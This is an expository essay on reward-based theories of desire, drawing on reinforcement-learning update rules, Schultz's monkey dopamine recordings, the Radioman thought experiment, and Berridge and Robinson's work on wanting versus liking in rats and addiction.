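# Do reinforcement learners want their reward? Reward-based theories of desire and their critics

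## What reward is, what desire is, and three answers to the question

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Computer scientists build programs that learn this way, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model learning in animals. Some philosophers have also used reinforcement learning to explain what desire is. This has led to disagreement among both philosophers and AI researchers about whether a creature or program that learns from reward also wants its reward.

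In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds a piece of cheese. Suppose that after some repetitions the mouse runs to the feeder as soon as it hears the sound. A signal in its brain marked the cheese as good, and that signal changed its behaviour. There are three answers to what the mouse wants. It may want the signal, in which case cheese is only a way of getting it, and an electrode that produced the same signal would work equally well. It may want the cheese, or the eating, or something else that regularly came with the signal. Or it may want nothing, and the signal has only changed what it does when it hears the sound. The last answer seems strange for a mouse, but much less strange for a program a few lines long, which can learn by the same rule.

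### Two learning rules

A reinforcement learner acts in an environment, which is everything outside the learner that it can affect but not change at will. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action, and the *reward signal* is the number the learner receives on a given occasion. The *policy* is whatever in the learner turns observations into actions. The *value function* is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from a situation.

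Reward and value are easy to confuse. The philosopher Haas uses coffee to distinguish them in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding while grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking. Estimates of value usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* by the machine learning researcher Murphy (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17. A learner that maximises discounted reward therefore prefers the shorter route.

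Many learners improve their value estimates by the *temporal-difference rule*. Haas explains the idea with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she lowers it to 60%. She could wait until Saturday to find out how wrong Monday's forecast was. The temporal-difference method is to correct Monday's forecast on Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast already rests on better information. In symbols, where r is the reward just received, s the present state and s′ the next one:

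error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + η × error

The first line gives the *prediction error*, the difference between the learner's new estimate, which includes the reward just received, and its estimate from a moment before. The second line moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, by a fraction set by the learning rate, η (eta).

Suppose the mouse begins with no expectations, so V(sound) = 0. The cheese gives a reward of 1, after which the trial ends and there is nothing more to expect. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With a learning rate of one half, the value of the sound rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1, and the cheese, now fully expected, produces almost no error. If the experimenter then withholds the cheese, the error is about −1 and the value falls back to about 0.5. Earlier cues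 can also gain value without being directly paired with cheese. Suppose the sound has a value of 1, γ is 0.9, and a light with no value yet comes on before the sound. The step from light to sound brings no reward, but it yields an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which raises the value of the light.

Knowing how good each state is does not yet tell a learner what to do, so many methods estimate a value for each action in each state and pick the action with the highest. *Policy-gradient* methods take another course and adjust the policy itself. Here the policy is a function π with adjustable numbers θ (theta), its parameters, and it gives each available action a probability. The classic version, REINFORCE, uses the return G, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually followed an action, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. The update is:

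θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken, a, more probable in state s. The step size α (alpha) is a small constant. The update makes the action more likely in proportion to how much reward followed. A return of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

The formula is easiest to derive for a task with a single step. The expected return is then the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its return. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected return is therefore the average of G × ∇ log π over the actions the policy takes, and each action taken provides one sample of that average. In longer tasks, changing the policy also changes which states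 the learner meets, but the policy gradient theorem shows that the formula keeps the same form.

Suppose the mouse chooses between a left and a right feeder, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of going left at 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so the chance of going left is 50%. The mouse goes left and gets a return of 1. With a step size of 0.2, θ rises to 0.1 and the chance of going left rises to 52.5%. A return of 2 would have raised it to 55%.

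In this rule the reward multiplies the update. The policy does not need the reward as an input and can compute action probabilities from the state alone. Murphy's general scheme has the same separation. The policy picks an action based on the learner's internal state, while a learning algorithm uses the reward to change the policy's parameters more slowly. A designer can also feed past rewards to the policy, as in Murphy's example of a gambler at a row of slot machines, who must remember earlier payouts to judge which machine is best. But learning does not require the policy to receive rewards, and the argument that reward need not become a learner's aim starts from that fact.

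### What "reward" means

In ordinary speech, a reward is either something one person gives another for merit, like money for returning a lost wallet, or something a person enjoys. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, uses a technical definition from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which a reward is whatever triggers a particular sort of learning. A reward in this sense requires no effort, and a person cannot receive one without noticing, whereas they could overlook a bonus paid into an account they seldom use.

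Scientists also use the word "reward" in different ways. Neuroscientists often call the cheese the reward, whereas in machine learning the reward is a numerical signal. "The mouse wants its reward" may therefore be plainly true if the reward is the cheese, but quite doubtful if it is the signal. An engineer writes a program's reward function, usually as code outside the learner, but nobody writes one for a mouse. Haas cites the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward: no outside party gives an animal points as a video game does, and animals seem to have no channel for rewards apart from their ordinary senses. The brain must make a reward out of a taste or a touch, and how it does so remains an open question.

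Textbooks also describe maximising reward as the agent's goal. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be understood as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". An engineer who calls reward the agent's goal may only be stating how she judges policies, which leaves open what, if anything, the agent wants.

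De Font-Reaulx makes a similar distinction between two roles of reward in the standard theory, as the signal that updates the learner and as the quantity the learner is supposed to maximise. He argues that in animals and people, different things fill these roles. Light on the retina updates our sense of how far away a tree is, but we judge the tree's distance, not the state of the retina. On his view, a reward signal is likewise evidence about what he calls basic value, which is what the mind pursues. This would rule out the first answer for the mouse, since an artificially produced signal would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The proposal is still a sketch, since De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. He also grants that a systematically misleading signal, such as a taste for sugar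 where healthy eating is what has value, will teach the wrong values.

### What desire is

A person desires something *intrinsically* if she wants it for its own sake, and *instrumentally* if she wants it as a means to something else. She can desire the same thing in both ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. A *realizer desire* is a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one wants. Someone who wants to be civil may want to keep quiet when a drunk wakes him at night, because keeping quiet is a way of being civil rather than a means to it. The first answer about the mouse, in its strong form, concerns intrinsic desire. A learner that sought a high reward signal only because cheese tends to follow would desire the signal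 instrumentally.

A *standing* desire is one a person has even while asleep, like a wish for new skates that lasts for months but only occasionally comes to mind. An *occurrent* desire is active at the moment and may be moving the person to act. The difference matters because a reward signal is brief, so it could at most be an occurrent desire, while a mouse that wants cheese presumably wants it between meals too.

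Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the main theories of desire by whether they treat action, pleasure, or learning from reward as essential to it. All three usually accompany a desire, and the dispute is over which of them makes it a desire.

Most philosophers have favoured the action theory, according to which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, observe that philosophers presuppose this view far more often than they defend it in detail. The crudest version implies that stutterers want to stutter, because they are disposed to do so. Robert Stalnaker's version avoids this by adding belief: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants tea will go to the kitchen or to the shop, depending on where she thinks the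 tea is. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, allows perception and memory to play the same role as belief, so that the theory can cover animals. A mouse that follows the cheese when the experimenter moves it would then desire cheese. The theory can also account for standing desires, because a disposition lasts through sleep. However, some wishes, such as the wish never to have been born, seem to have little to do with action. The philosopher Dennis Stampe raises another problem with the example of a tennis player who believes that a certain way of serving will make him double-fault, and who becomes so nervous at the thought that he serves in just that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, even though he does not want one.

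On the pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. Galen Strawson supports this with the Weather Watchers, imaginary beings rooted to the ground who care deeply about the weather but cannot act in any way. They seem to have desires, and if they do, action is not essential to desire. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, amends the theory to deal with desires that vanish once a person expects to satisfy them. In his example, a woman wants to watch a certain sport again only as long as she does not know whether she will get the chance. Once she believes she will watch it, she loses interest, so the belief never gives her pleasure. Smithies therefore ties desire to the pleasure one takes in *imagining* the thing. Critics of pleasure theories reply that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one wants, and so cannot be the wanting itself. If the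 pleasure theory is right, a program that feels nothing has no desires, however well it learns.

According to the reward theory, which Schroeder developed and later defended with Arpaly, to desire something is, roughly, for one's representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Action and pleasure are typical effects of desire, but only the learning is essential to it. On this theory, the mouse wants the cheese because representing cheese triggers the learning signal, and it need not want the signal itself. The case for the theory rests on neuroscience and draws little on the everyday idea of desire, which people acquire without studying learning. Many find it hard to accept the theory's implication that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still desire sunny days, provided it could represent them and learn in the right way.

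### Radioman

The best-known objection to the action theory comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who in 1993 imagined himself in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Later writers call this character Radioman. He does not turn radios on to hear music, news or anything else, he gets no pleasure from it, and he can give no reason for it. The action theory implies that this disposition alone amounts to a desire to turn on radios, which seems false to Quinn and many of his readers.

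Quinn's own complaint is about reasons. He writes that the disposition may explain causally why Radioman reaches for the switch, but "it does not make the act sensible", even when he would lose nothing by turning the radio on. Smithies turns this into an argument against the action theory. Every intrinsic desire gives its owner some reason to act on it, but Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, so he has no intrinsic desire to do so. By stipulation, he has no instrumental desire to do so either. The argument depends on its first premise, which several moral philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, have disputed.

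Pineda-Oliva accepts the action theory's verdict that Radioman wants to turn on radios. In his view, the case seems odd only because the action serves no further end, which is also true of plenty of ordinary actions, such as following a bird's flight for its own sake. He offers a variant in which the strange state disposes a person to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, this person turns on a radio, opens a window to the traffic or starts to sing, and we would readily say that he wants noise. The variant is persuasive, but that may be because this person finds different means to one end, while Radioman, as Quinn describes him, may have only a fixed response to a sight. Pineda-Oliva himself uses this kind of flexibility elsewhere to distinguish desires from habits.

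Others doubt that the Radioman case supports any rival theory. According to Lauria and Deonna, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker object to the common explanation that he lacks a desire because he sees nothing good in what he does. They argue that his behaviour would be just as puzzling if he thought it good, for no further reason, to turn on radios.

A program trained by policy-gradient updates to switch on radios closely resembles Radioman. Training has given it a disposition, but the update rule doesn't require it to see any point in the act. The crude action theory implies that the program wants radios to be on. On Stalnaker's version, whether it wants this depends on whether it would look for another way to turn them on when the switch is broken. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that their theory escapes the objection because it doesn't count a mere disposition to act as a desire. Pober points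 out that the example can be changed so that Radioman's reward system produces the right kind of learning signal whenever he turns on a radio, with everything else unchanged. The reward theory then seems to imply that he wants radios to be on, although he still sees no point in it.

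## Monkeys, juice and the theory that desiring is treating something as a reward

The reward theory of desire relies heavily on experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his collaborators from the 1980s onwards. They recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were working for food or juice. These neurons are in the midbrain and release dopamine in regions involved in movement, motivation and learning. Their activity resembled the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule. Schroeder took this as evidence that the brain has a system for learning from reward, and he proposed that desires are part of that system.

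### The recordings

*Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg 1993) reports on two macaques that pressed levers for apple juice. Each monkey faced two levers, with a green light above each and a yellow light between them. One of the green lights showed which lever to press, and the yellow light was the signal to move. If the monkey pressed the correct lever, a spout delivered a drop of juice to its mouth half a second later. The experimenters restricted the monkeys' water on weekdays, so the animals were usually thirsty when they worked.

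The monkeys learned three versions of the task in turn. At first the green and yellow lights came on together. Then the green light came on exactly one second before the yellow. In the hardest version the green light went off after a second, and the monkey had to remember the lever until the yellow light came on at an unpredictable moment a second or two later. Throughout, the experimenters recorded 239 neurons, one at a time, with a fine electrode.

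While the monkeys were still learning a version of the task, 19 of 76 neurons (25%) fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had mastered it, only 14 of 163 (9%) did. The juice had not changed, but by then the monkeys could predict it. A responding neuron's firing rate rose from about 4.5 impulses a second to about 15.

Many neurons also responded to the lights. When the green light always came one second before the yellow, 17 of 35 neurons in the trained monkeys responded to the green light and only 3 to the yellow, although the yellow light was the signal to move and came closer to the juice. These monkeys already knew the yellow light from a simpler task, so the experiment could not show from the start how a response moves from juice to light. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes that change in a monkey new to the task.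 At first, most of its dopamine neurons fired just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as a small light came on, and the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice.

The monkeys in the 1993 experiment sometimes pressed the wrong lever and got nothing. The experimenters had recorded more than ten of these failed trials for nine of the neurons that responded to juice. All nine neurons fired less, by 59% on average, at the moment when the juice would normally have come. Nothing the monkeys could see or hear happened at that moment, not even the click of the juice valve, so their brains must have kept track of when the juice was due.

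Other tests by the same group show that the neurons respond to the juice itself. When the experimenters closed the juice tube but let the valve click as usual, neurons that normally fired at the juice stayed quiet. A piece of apple produced the same kind of burst as juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth did not.

### The learning rule applied to the monkeys

Suppose a single light comes on before the juice, the juice has a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. An untrained monkey expects nothing. A trained monkey expects a reward of 1 from the moment the light comes on, but still expects nothing before that, because it cannot tell when the next trial will start. The prediction error is the reward, plus the value now, minus the value a moment before:

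| Event | Reward | Value now | Value a moment before | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Juice withheld, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

The dip comes at the right time only if the value stays at 1 until the juice is due. Schultz and colleagues keep it there in their computer model by treating the light as a series of separate cues (the light one step ago, two steps ago, and so on), each with its own adjustable weight. They simulated trials with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. The error occurred at step 60 on the first trial and moved with training to step 10, the earliest cue. When they left out the reward on one trial partway through training, the error at step 60 became strongly negative.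 They admit that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such stretches of time.

The rule also explains why the neurons did not respond to the yellow light when it followed the green by exactly one second. The monkey already expected juice by then, so the yellow light gave it no new information. When the gap was unpredictable, 36 of 73 neurons did respond to it. A learner that discounts later rewards would also show an error in that case, because the light means the juice is coming sooner than it might have.

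Behavioural experiments give independent evidence that learning depends on error. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then begins to accompany the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, an effect psychologists call *blocking*. Food follows the sound every time, but the light already fully predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

Some details fit less well. In 1993 Schultz and colleagues thought the bursts were responses to anything important enough to grab the animal's attention, not prediction errors. They also reported that the dips disappeared once the monkeys had mastered a task, which is when the rule implies that they should be largest. The 1997 paper does show a dip after learning. Perhaps practised monkeys sometimes noticed their mistake early and stopped expecting juice before it was due. Later experiments delivered the juice half a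 second earlier or later than usual. The neurons fired at the unexpected time in both cases, but they dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. The simple calculation above would give a dip in both cases, so the monkeys seem to have treated the early juice as the juice they were expecting.

Later experiments mostly supported the prediction-error interpretation. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, found that the responses followed changes in the monkeys' predictions within individual learning episodes. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps and rewards, in which response size closely matched the temporal-difference error at each step. Some neuroscientists still doubt that dopamine neurons compute reward, and this dispute matters most for addiction.

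### The reward theory

Schroeder presented the reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Arpaly developed it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They write in the later book, in a passage Pober quotes, that to have an intrinsic desire for something to be the case is "to constitute" it "as a reward". On this view, juice is a reward for the monkey only because its brain uses representations of juice to produce a learning signal. The brain makes juice a reward rather than discovering that it already is one. Arpaly and Schroeder give a parallel account of aversion, based on a separate system for learning from punishment.

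Arpaly and Schroeder reach this definition by treating desire as a *natural kind*, a kind of thing whose nature scientists can discover. We pick out water by familiar features, such as being the clear liquid in rivers, but chemists discovered what it is, and ice turned out to be water although it isn't liquid. Similarly, we pick out desires by how they usually move us to act and affect our feelings and thoughts. If a single kind of thing in the brain has these effects, and scientists find that kind useful for explanation and prediction, then desire is that kind of thing. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that the reward system fits this description. On their view, the familiar effects help us identify desire but need not be part of what it is.

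The method can also fail, as it did with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Pober notes that some philosophers would drop a mental category from science if it split up in the same way. So the theory needs one system to be responsible for most of what desires do.

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the theory with Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner is more experienced. As she moves towards him, he takes a matching step back. She smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or something it stands for, was a reward for him, and he becomes more likely to take that step in future. On the theory, he therefore wants his partner to smile. Pober suggests that this is a realizer desire, since the smile counts as an instance of her approval, which Juan wants for its own sake. The example shows that to work out what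 someone wants, one must know both that a learning signal occurred and which representation produced it.

For Schroeder, a standing desire is a way the reward system is organized, so that representing the desired thing would contribute to a learning signal. The signal itself is too brief to be the desire. Pober compares this to a light bulb and its switch. Representing a smile flips the switch, and the signal is the light coming on. Juan has the desire as long as the wiring is in place, even when the light is off.

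After training, expected juice produces no burst, yet the monkey has surely not stopped wanting juice. The word "contribute" makes the theory consistent with this. As the table shows, the juice still adds 1 to the error, while the expectation subtracts 1. When the experimenters withhold the juice, the total falls to −1, so the juice must have been contributing even when it produced no burst.

The light raises the opposite problem, because after training it does produce a burst. Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on the theory, intrinsic desires involve representations that can keep producing reward signals without a continuing link to anything else. The light needs such a link. If juice stopped following it, the light would gradually lose its value, while an unexpected drop of juice would still produce a burst. So the monkey does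 not want the light for its own sake. In the learning rule, intrinsically desired things enter the calculation as reward, and the light enters only through the value estimate.

### Why pleasure and action are only effects

The three faces of desire in Schroeder's title are action, pleasure and reward. He argues that only reward is essential, partly because intentions and habits also cause action, so the tendency to cause action does not distinguish desires from them. He also argues that in mild depression pleasure seems to fade more than desire does. A mildly depressed mother may want her children to do well as much as ever, yet feel little when they do.

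Schroeder's more ambitious argument, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), concerns the order of events in the brain. Seeing a friend may lead the brain to prepare several incompatible movements at once, such as a hug and a handshake. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold back all movements by default. They then release one, depending on what the person perceives and thinks and on how much dopamine reaches the basal ganglia. Increased activity in the reward system also normally causes pleasure, as studies with electrical stimulation, drugs and brain imaging have shown. Reward signals thus come before both action and pleasure. Schroeder concludes that desire is their common cause, which would mean that a desire can survive the loss of either effect.

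Schroeder supports this account with evidence from Parkinson's disease, in which the cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia die. Patients find it increasingly hard to start moving or to switch from one action to another, and a total loss of this dopamine causes complete paralysis. Yet they do not change their minds about what they have reason to do. He uses this evidence against philosophers such as Scanlon, who hold that judgements about reasons are what move us to act. If the reward signals were those judgements, a paralysed patient would have stopped making them, which seems false.

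The leading theory of Tourette syndrome is that the basal ganglia fail to hold back some of the movements the brain has prepared. Patients describe the resulting tics as involuntary and the urges behind them as alien. Schroeder infers that perception and thought can cause movement without the normal influence of reward, but that the resulting movement is unlike ordinary action. Behme, in her review of *Three Faces of Desire* (2005), is not convinced by his use of the syndrome because she finds it unclear why a theory of desire should treat normal and disordered behaviour in the same way.

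Another experiment distinguishes reward learning from conscious memory. Knowlton and colleagues asked people to guess, over many trials, whether an arbitrary picture predicted rain or sunshine, and told them after each guess whether they were right. People with amnesia improved almost as quickly as healthy people, although they could not remember the earlier trials. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the trials normally but kept guessing almost at random. The brain's reward signals therefore seem to support a kind of learning that does not require people to remember, or even notice, what they have learned.

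This evidence makes it plausible that reward signals matter for both action and learning, but it gives less support to the claim that learning is what makes something a desire. An action theorist could welcome the Parkinson's findings, since they show that dopamine helps to start movements. The disease also raises a problem for the reward theory similar to the one Schroeder raises for Scanlon. If a desire is a link between a representation and a reward signal, then a patient who lost the cells that produce the signal would lose her desires, but paralysed patients seem to want to move. Schroeder could reply that a neighbouring group of dopamine cells, which produces the other half of the signal, may still be working. But the theory would then imply that whether a patient wants to move depends on how far the disease has spread, which is odd.

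The claim about pleasure is even less secure. According to Katz, leading researchers such as Kent Berridge and Bernard Balleine sometimes place pleasure before the learning signal, and the relevant circuits may run in loops, with no clear first step. If pleasure helps produce the signal, pleasure is not merely an effect of it. Katz also objects that the argument from depression concerns standing desires, such as the mother's lasting concern for her children, whereas defenders of the pleasure theory mostly had occurrent desires in mind. They could accept that her standing desire survives, but add that it counts as a desire only because of its connection with occurrent ones.

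### What the monkey wants

As with the mouse and its cheese, the reward theory implies that the monkey wants juice, not dopamine or the learning signal. A desire gets its content from the representation that drives the signal, which in the monkey is a representation of juice. The signal could not supply the content by itself, because a piece of apple produces the same burst. In a related point, Schultz and his co-authors warned in 1997 that an animal with only this signal to learn from might come to approach food when it was thirsty.

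The theory allows for a desire for dopamine. A neuroscientist can think about her own dopamine levels, and if the thought of a high level fed into her reward system in the right way, she would want a high level. But this desire would be unusual and would require some knowledge of the brain. A macaque presumably has no representation of dopamine, so on this theory it cannot want dopamine, even though its learning depends on it.

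The lever experiments do not establish this answer by themselves, because juice and a good signal go together in the task. A monkey that cared only about its own signal would also press the correct lever, if only to avoid the dip. To test which one the monkey cares about, an experimenter has to produce the signal without the juice. Schultz and colleagues mention experiments in which rats press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Pathways associated with dopamine neurons are among the best places for the electrode, and the rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex.

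According to the reward theory, these rats need not want the signal. The electrode bypasses the rat's representations, so the rat need not perceive or think of anything as its goal. The stimulation makes bar-pressing more likely and gives the bar value by association, much as juice gave value to the light. Unless the stimulation also causes a sensation that feeds into the reward system, the rat has a strong learned tendency to press the bar but no intrinsic desire behind it. This account is consistent, but it conflicts with an ordinary test of what an animal wants, which is what it will give up food to get.

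"Juice" may also be the wrong description of what the monkey wants. A drop of juice is sweet and wet, and it relieves thirst. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder treats the desire for food as instrumental, because it comes and goes with hunger. On his view, we want a stable internal state, such as a certain level of blood sugar, for its own sake, though we are not conscious of wanting it. By the same reasoning, a thirsty monkey would want juice only as a means to a proper balance of water and salt.

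Katz finds this hard to believe of a hungry child reaching for a bread roll, since the child surely wants to eat the roll for its own sake. Katz seems to be right, because wanting something as a means normally involves some idea of what it is a means to, and neither the child nor the monkey needs to have any idea of blood chemistry. Schroeder's later chapter, however, includes tasting peaches among the things a person might want for their own sake. If the taste of juice feeds directly into the monkey's reward system, the theory can allow that the monkey wants the taste as well as the water.

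### Two meanings of "reward"

Katz also questions whether we can learn anything about desire from a theory of learning. He reconstructs part of Schroeder's reasoning as follows: learning theory reveals what reward is, and to receive a reward is to be given something one desires, so learning theory also reveals what desire is.

Katz objects that the argument switches from the technical sense of "reward" to the ordinary one. The technical sense arose with behaviourist psychology in the twentieth century, and learning theory deals only with rewards in that sense. Desire is connected with rewards in the ordinary sense, which change what people do later because those people consciously expect another reward. The argument is thus like inferring something about river banks from a theory of financial banks.

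Schroeder thinks the two meanings are closer than this, because common sense already recognises that rewards can change behaviour without foresight or awareness. This is sometimes true, as when a pupil gradually speaks up more in class because the teacher smiles when she does. But we would not ordinarily call every such influence a reward, and the argument works only if the two meanings pick out the same thing.

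A better reply is to drop the argument from the word "reward". As Pober presents it, the natural-kind method is to start from the effects of desire and look for whatever in the brain produces them. This would lead to the same system even if neuroscientists had named it something else, so the equivocation does no harm. The case for the theory then rests entirely on the claim that the reward system does what desires do, and on the choice of learning as its essential feature.

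The science alone does not show that learning is the fundamental part of desire. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, defines rewards by three functions: they produce learning, they attract us and guide our decisions, and they give pleasure. These are close to Schroeder's three faces of desire. Schultz adds that something can be a reward without having these effects every time, which fits the idea of a standing desire. But he does not treat learning as more fundamental than the other two functions. He says that desire requires at least a representation of the reward and directs behaviour towards a goal, which sounds as much like the action theory as the reward theory.

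### Radioman with a reward system

Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that Radioman wants radios to be on, but only because nothing in Quinn's story suggests that his reward system treats a playing radio as a reward. The modified Radioman is the same except that his reward system does treat a playing radio as a reward. Pober sets this case aside, but the learning rule suggests what would happen to him.

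If a playing radio counts as a reward for him, whatever regularly comes before it should gain value, first the sight of a radio, then perhaps the door of a shop that sells them. While the original Radioman turns on the radios he happens to come across, the modified one would gradually start to look for them, and if Schroeder is right about the brain, he would usually feel some pleasure when he found one. He would begin to resemble an ordinary radio enthusiast, and it would no longer seem strange to say that he wants radios to be on.

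The case stays strange only if we stipulate that the signal has none of these further effects and only strengthens the old disposition. Arpaly and Schroeder seem committed to saying that this man wants radios to be on, because they don't think desire requires pleasure or action. They could reply that, by their method, our reactions to bizarre examples should not count for much once we have discovered what desire is, just as someone's feeling that ice is not really water does not count against chemistry.

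But the action theorist can make the same reply about the original Radioman. If intuitions about strange cases carry little weight, Quinn's example is no longer a strong reason to prefer the reward theory, and if they carry a lot, the modified example counts against the reward theory too. The modification also doesn't answer Quinn's own complaint, which was about reasons. A learning signal would explain why Radioman's disposition grows stronger, but it would not give him any more reason to reach for the switch.

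## Addiction, and whether desire lies in reward received or reward expected

The reward theory requires a single system to underlie the action, pleasure and learning that go with desire. Experiments on rats suggest that wanting a thing and liking it depend on partly separate systems, and some psychologists think that addiction can make people want a drug more without liking it more. Their work has also led philosophers who place desire in the reward system to disagree about which part of that system it belongs to.

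### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine caused pleasure. To find out how much an animal liked a food, they measured how much it ate, how hard it worked for the food or whether it chose that food over another. These are all measures of wanting, so they could not reveal a difference between wanting and liking. The psychologists Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, measured liking separately, by rats' facial reactions. Newborn babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats react similarly, sticking out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar, and gaping and rubbing their chins when they taste bitter quinine. The experimenters pumped a little liquid into each rat's mouth through a tube, filmed its face in a mirror under the transparent floor, and counted these reactions in slow motion.

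To lower dopamine, the experimenters injected the brains of 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. Most of the rats then stopped eating and needed tube feeding. The results come from the 12 rats that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the first experiment. Eight of them had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, part of the basal ganglia. Three of those eight had lost more than 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, another area that dopamine neurons supply. The 12 rats still reacted to sugar and quinine much as healthy rats did, and reacted more positively to a stronger sugar solution.

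These reactions might have been reflexes, so Berridge and Robinson tested whether learning could change them. They gave the rats a new sweet liquid and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, rats with and without dopamine gaped at the taste they had liked. Rats whose forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem do not change their reactions this way, so the reactions seem to be more than reflexes. In a last experiment, diazepam, a drug that makes food more palatable to normal rats, increased the positive reactions of both groups.

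Berridge and Robinson conclude that rats need dopamine to want food, but not to like it or to learn new likes and dislikes. The claim about new likes goes beyond their evidence. They showed that a rat without dopamine can learn to dislike a taste, but they admit that whether it could learn to like one was still an open question. The learned dislike is also less of a problem for the reward theory than it may seem, because Arpaly and Schroeder attribute aversion to a separate system for learning from punishment.

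Raising dopamine increases wanting but leaves liking unchanged. When Berridge and Valenstein sent an electric current into the lateral hypothalamus of rats, the rats ate avidly, but their faces showed no more liking for the food and, if anything, slightly more dislike. The current activates many kinds of neuron besides dopamine neurons, so this experiment could not isolate the effect of dopamine. According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, however, other studies found that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, while manipulating dopamine does not reliably change how much they like it. Similarly, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that people with Parkinson's disease give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

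Robinson and Berridge call this kind of wanting *incentive salience*. Dopamine makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and hard to ignore. A person can want something in this sense without being aware of wanting it, or while sincerely trying to avoid it.

The rats are a problem for the pleasure theory of desire. They still enjoyed sugar, so the theory implies that they wanted it, but they would have starved with food beside them. A defender could compare them to the Weather Watchers, who want things but cannot act to get them, but the comparison is weak because rats with this kind of damage can still walk, chew and swallow.

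### How addiction could raise wanting alone

Addictive drugs activate the dopamine system. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated doses also make the system react more strongly in susceptible people, an effect they call *sensitization*, which can last for months or years after the last dose. Since the system produces wanting, the sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner triggers a stronger and stronger urge, even if the drug becomes no more pleasant, or less pleasant.

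The older view that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal does not easily explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, or why cocaine is so addictive when its withdrawal is often mild. Habit does not seem to be a sufficient explanation either, since addicts have to find new ways of getting money and drugs. Other researchers hold that dopamine activity is too low in addiction, citing brain scans that show fewer dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss, and that a response dependent on drug cues is hard to observe in a laboratory without them.

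Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt no effect and said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge see this as wanting without conscious desire. But it could also be reward-based learning without any wanting. Each dose may have made the press that produced it more likely, as a policy-gradient update would. Stalnaker's version of the action theory also does not support the claim that the users wanted what the cocaine button delivered, since they believed both buttons delivered the same thing.

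### The addict's desire and the addict's blame

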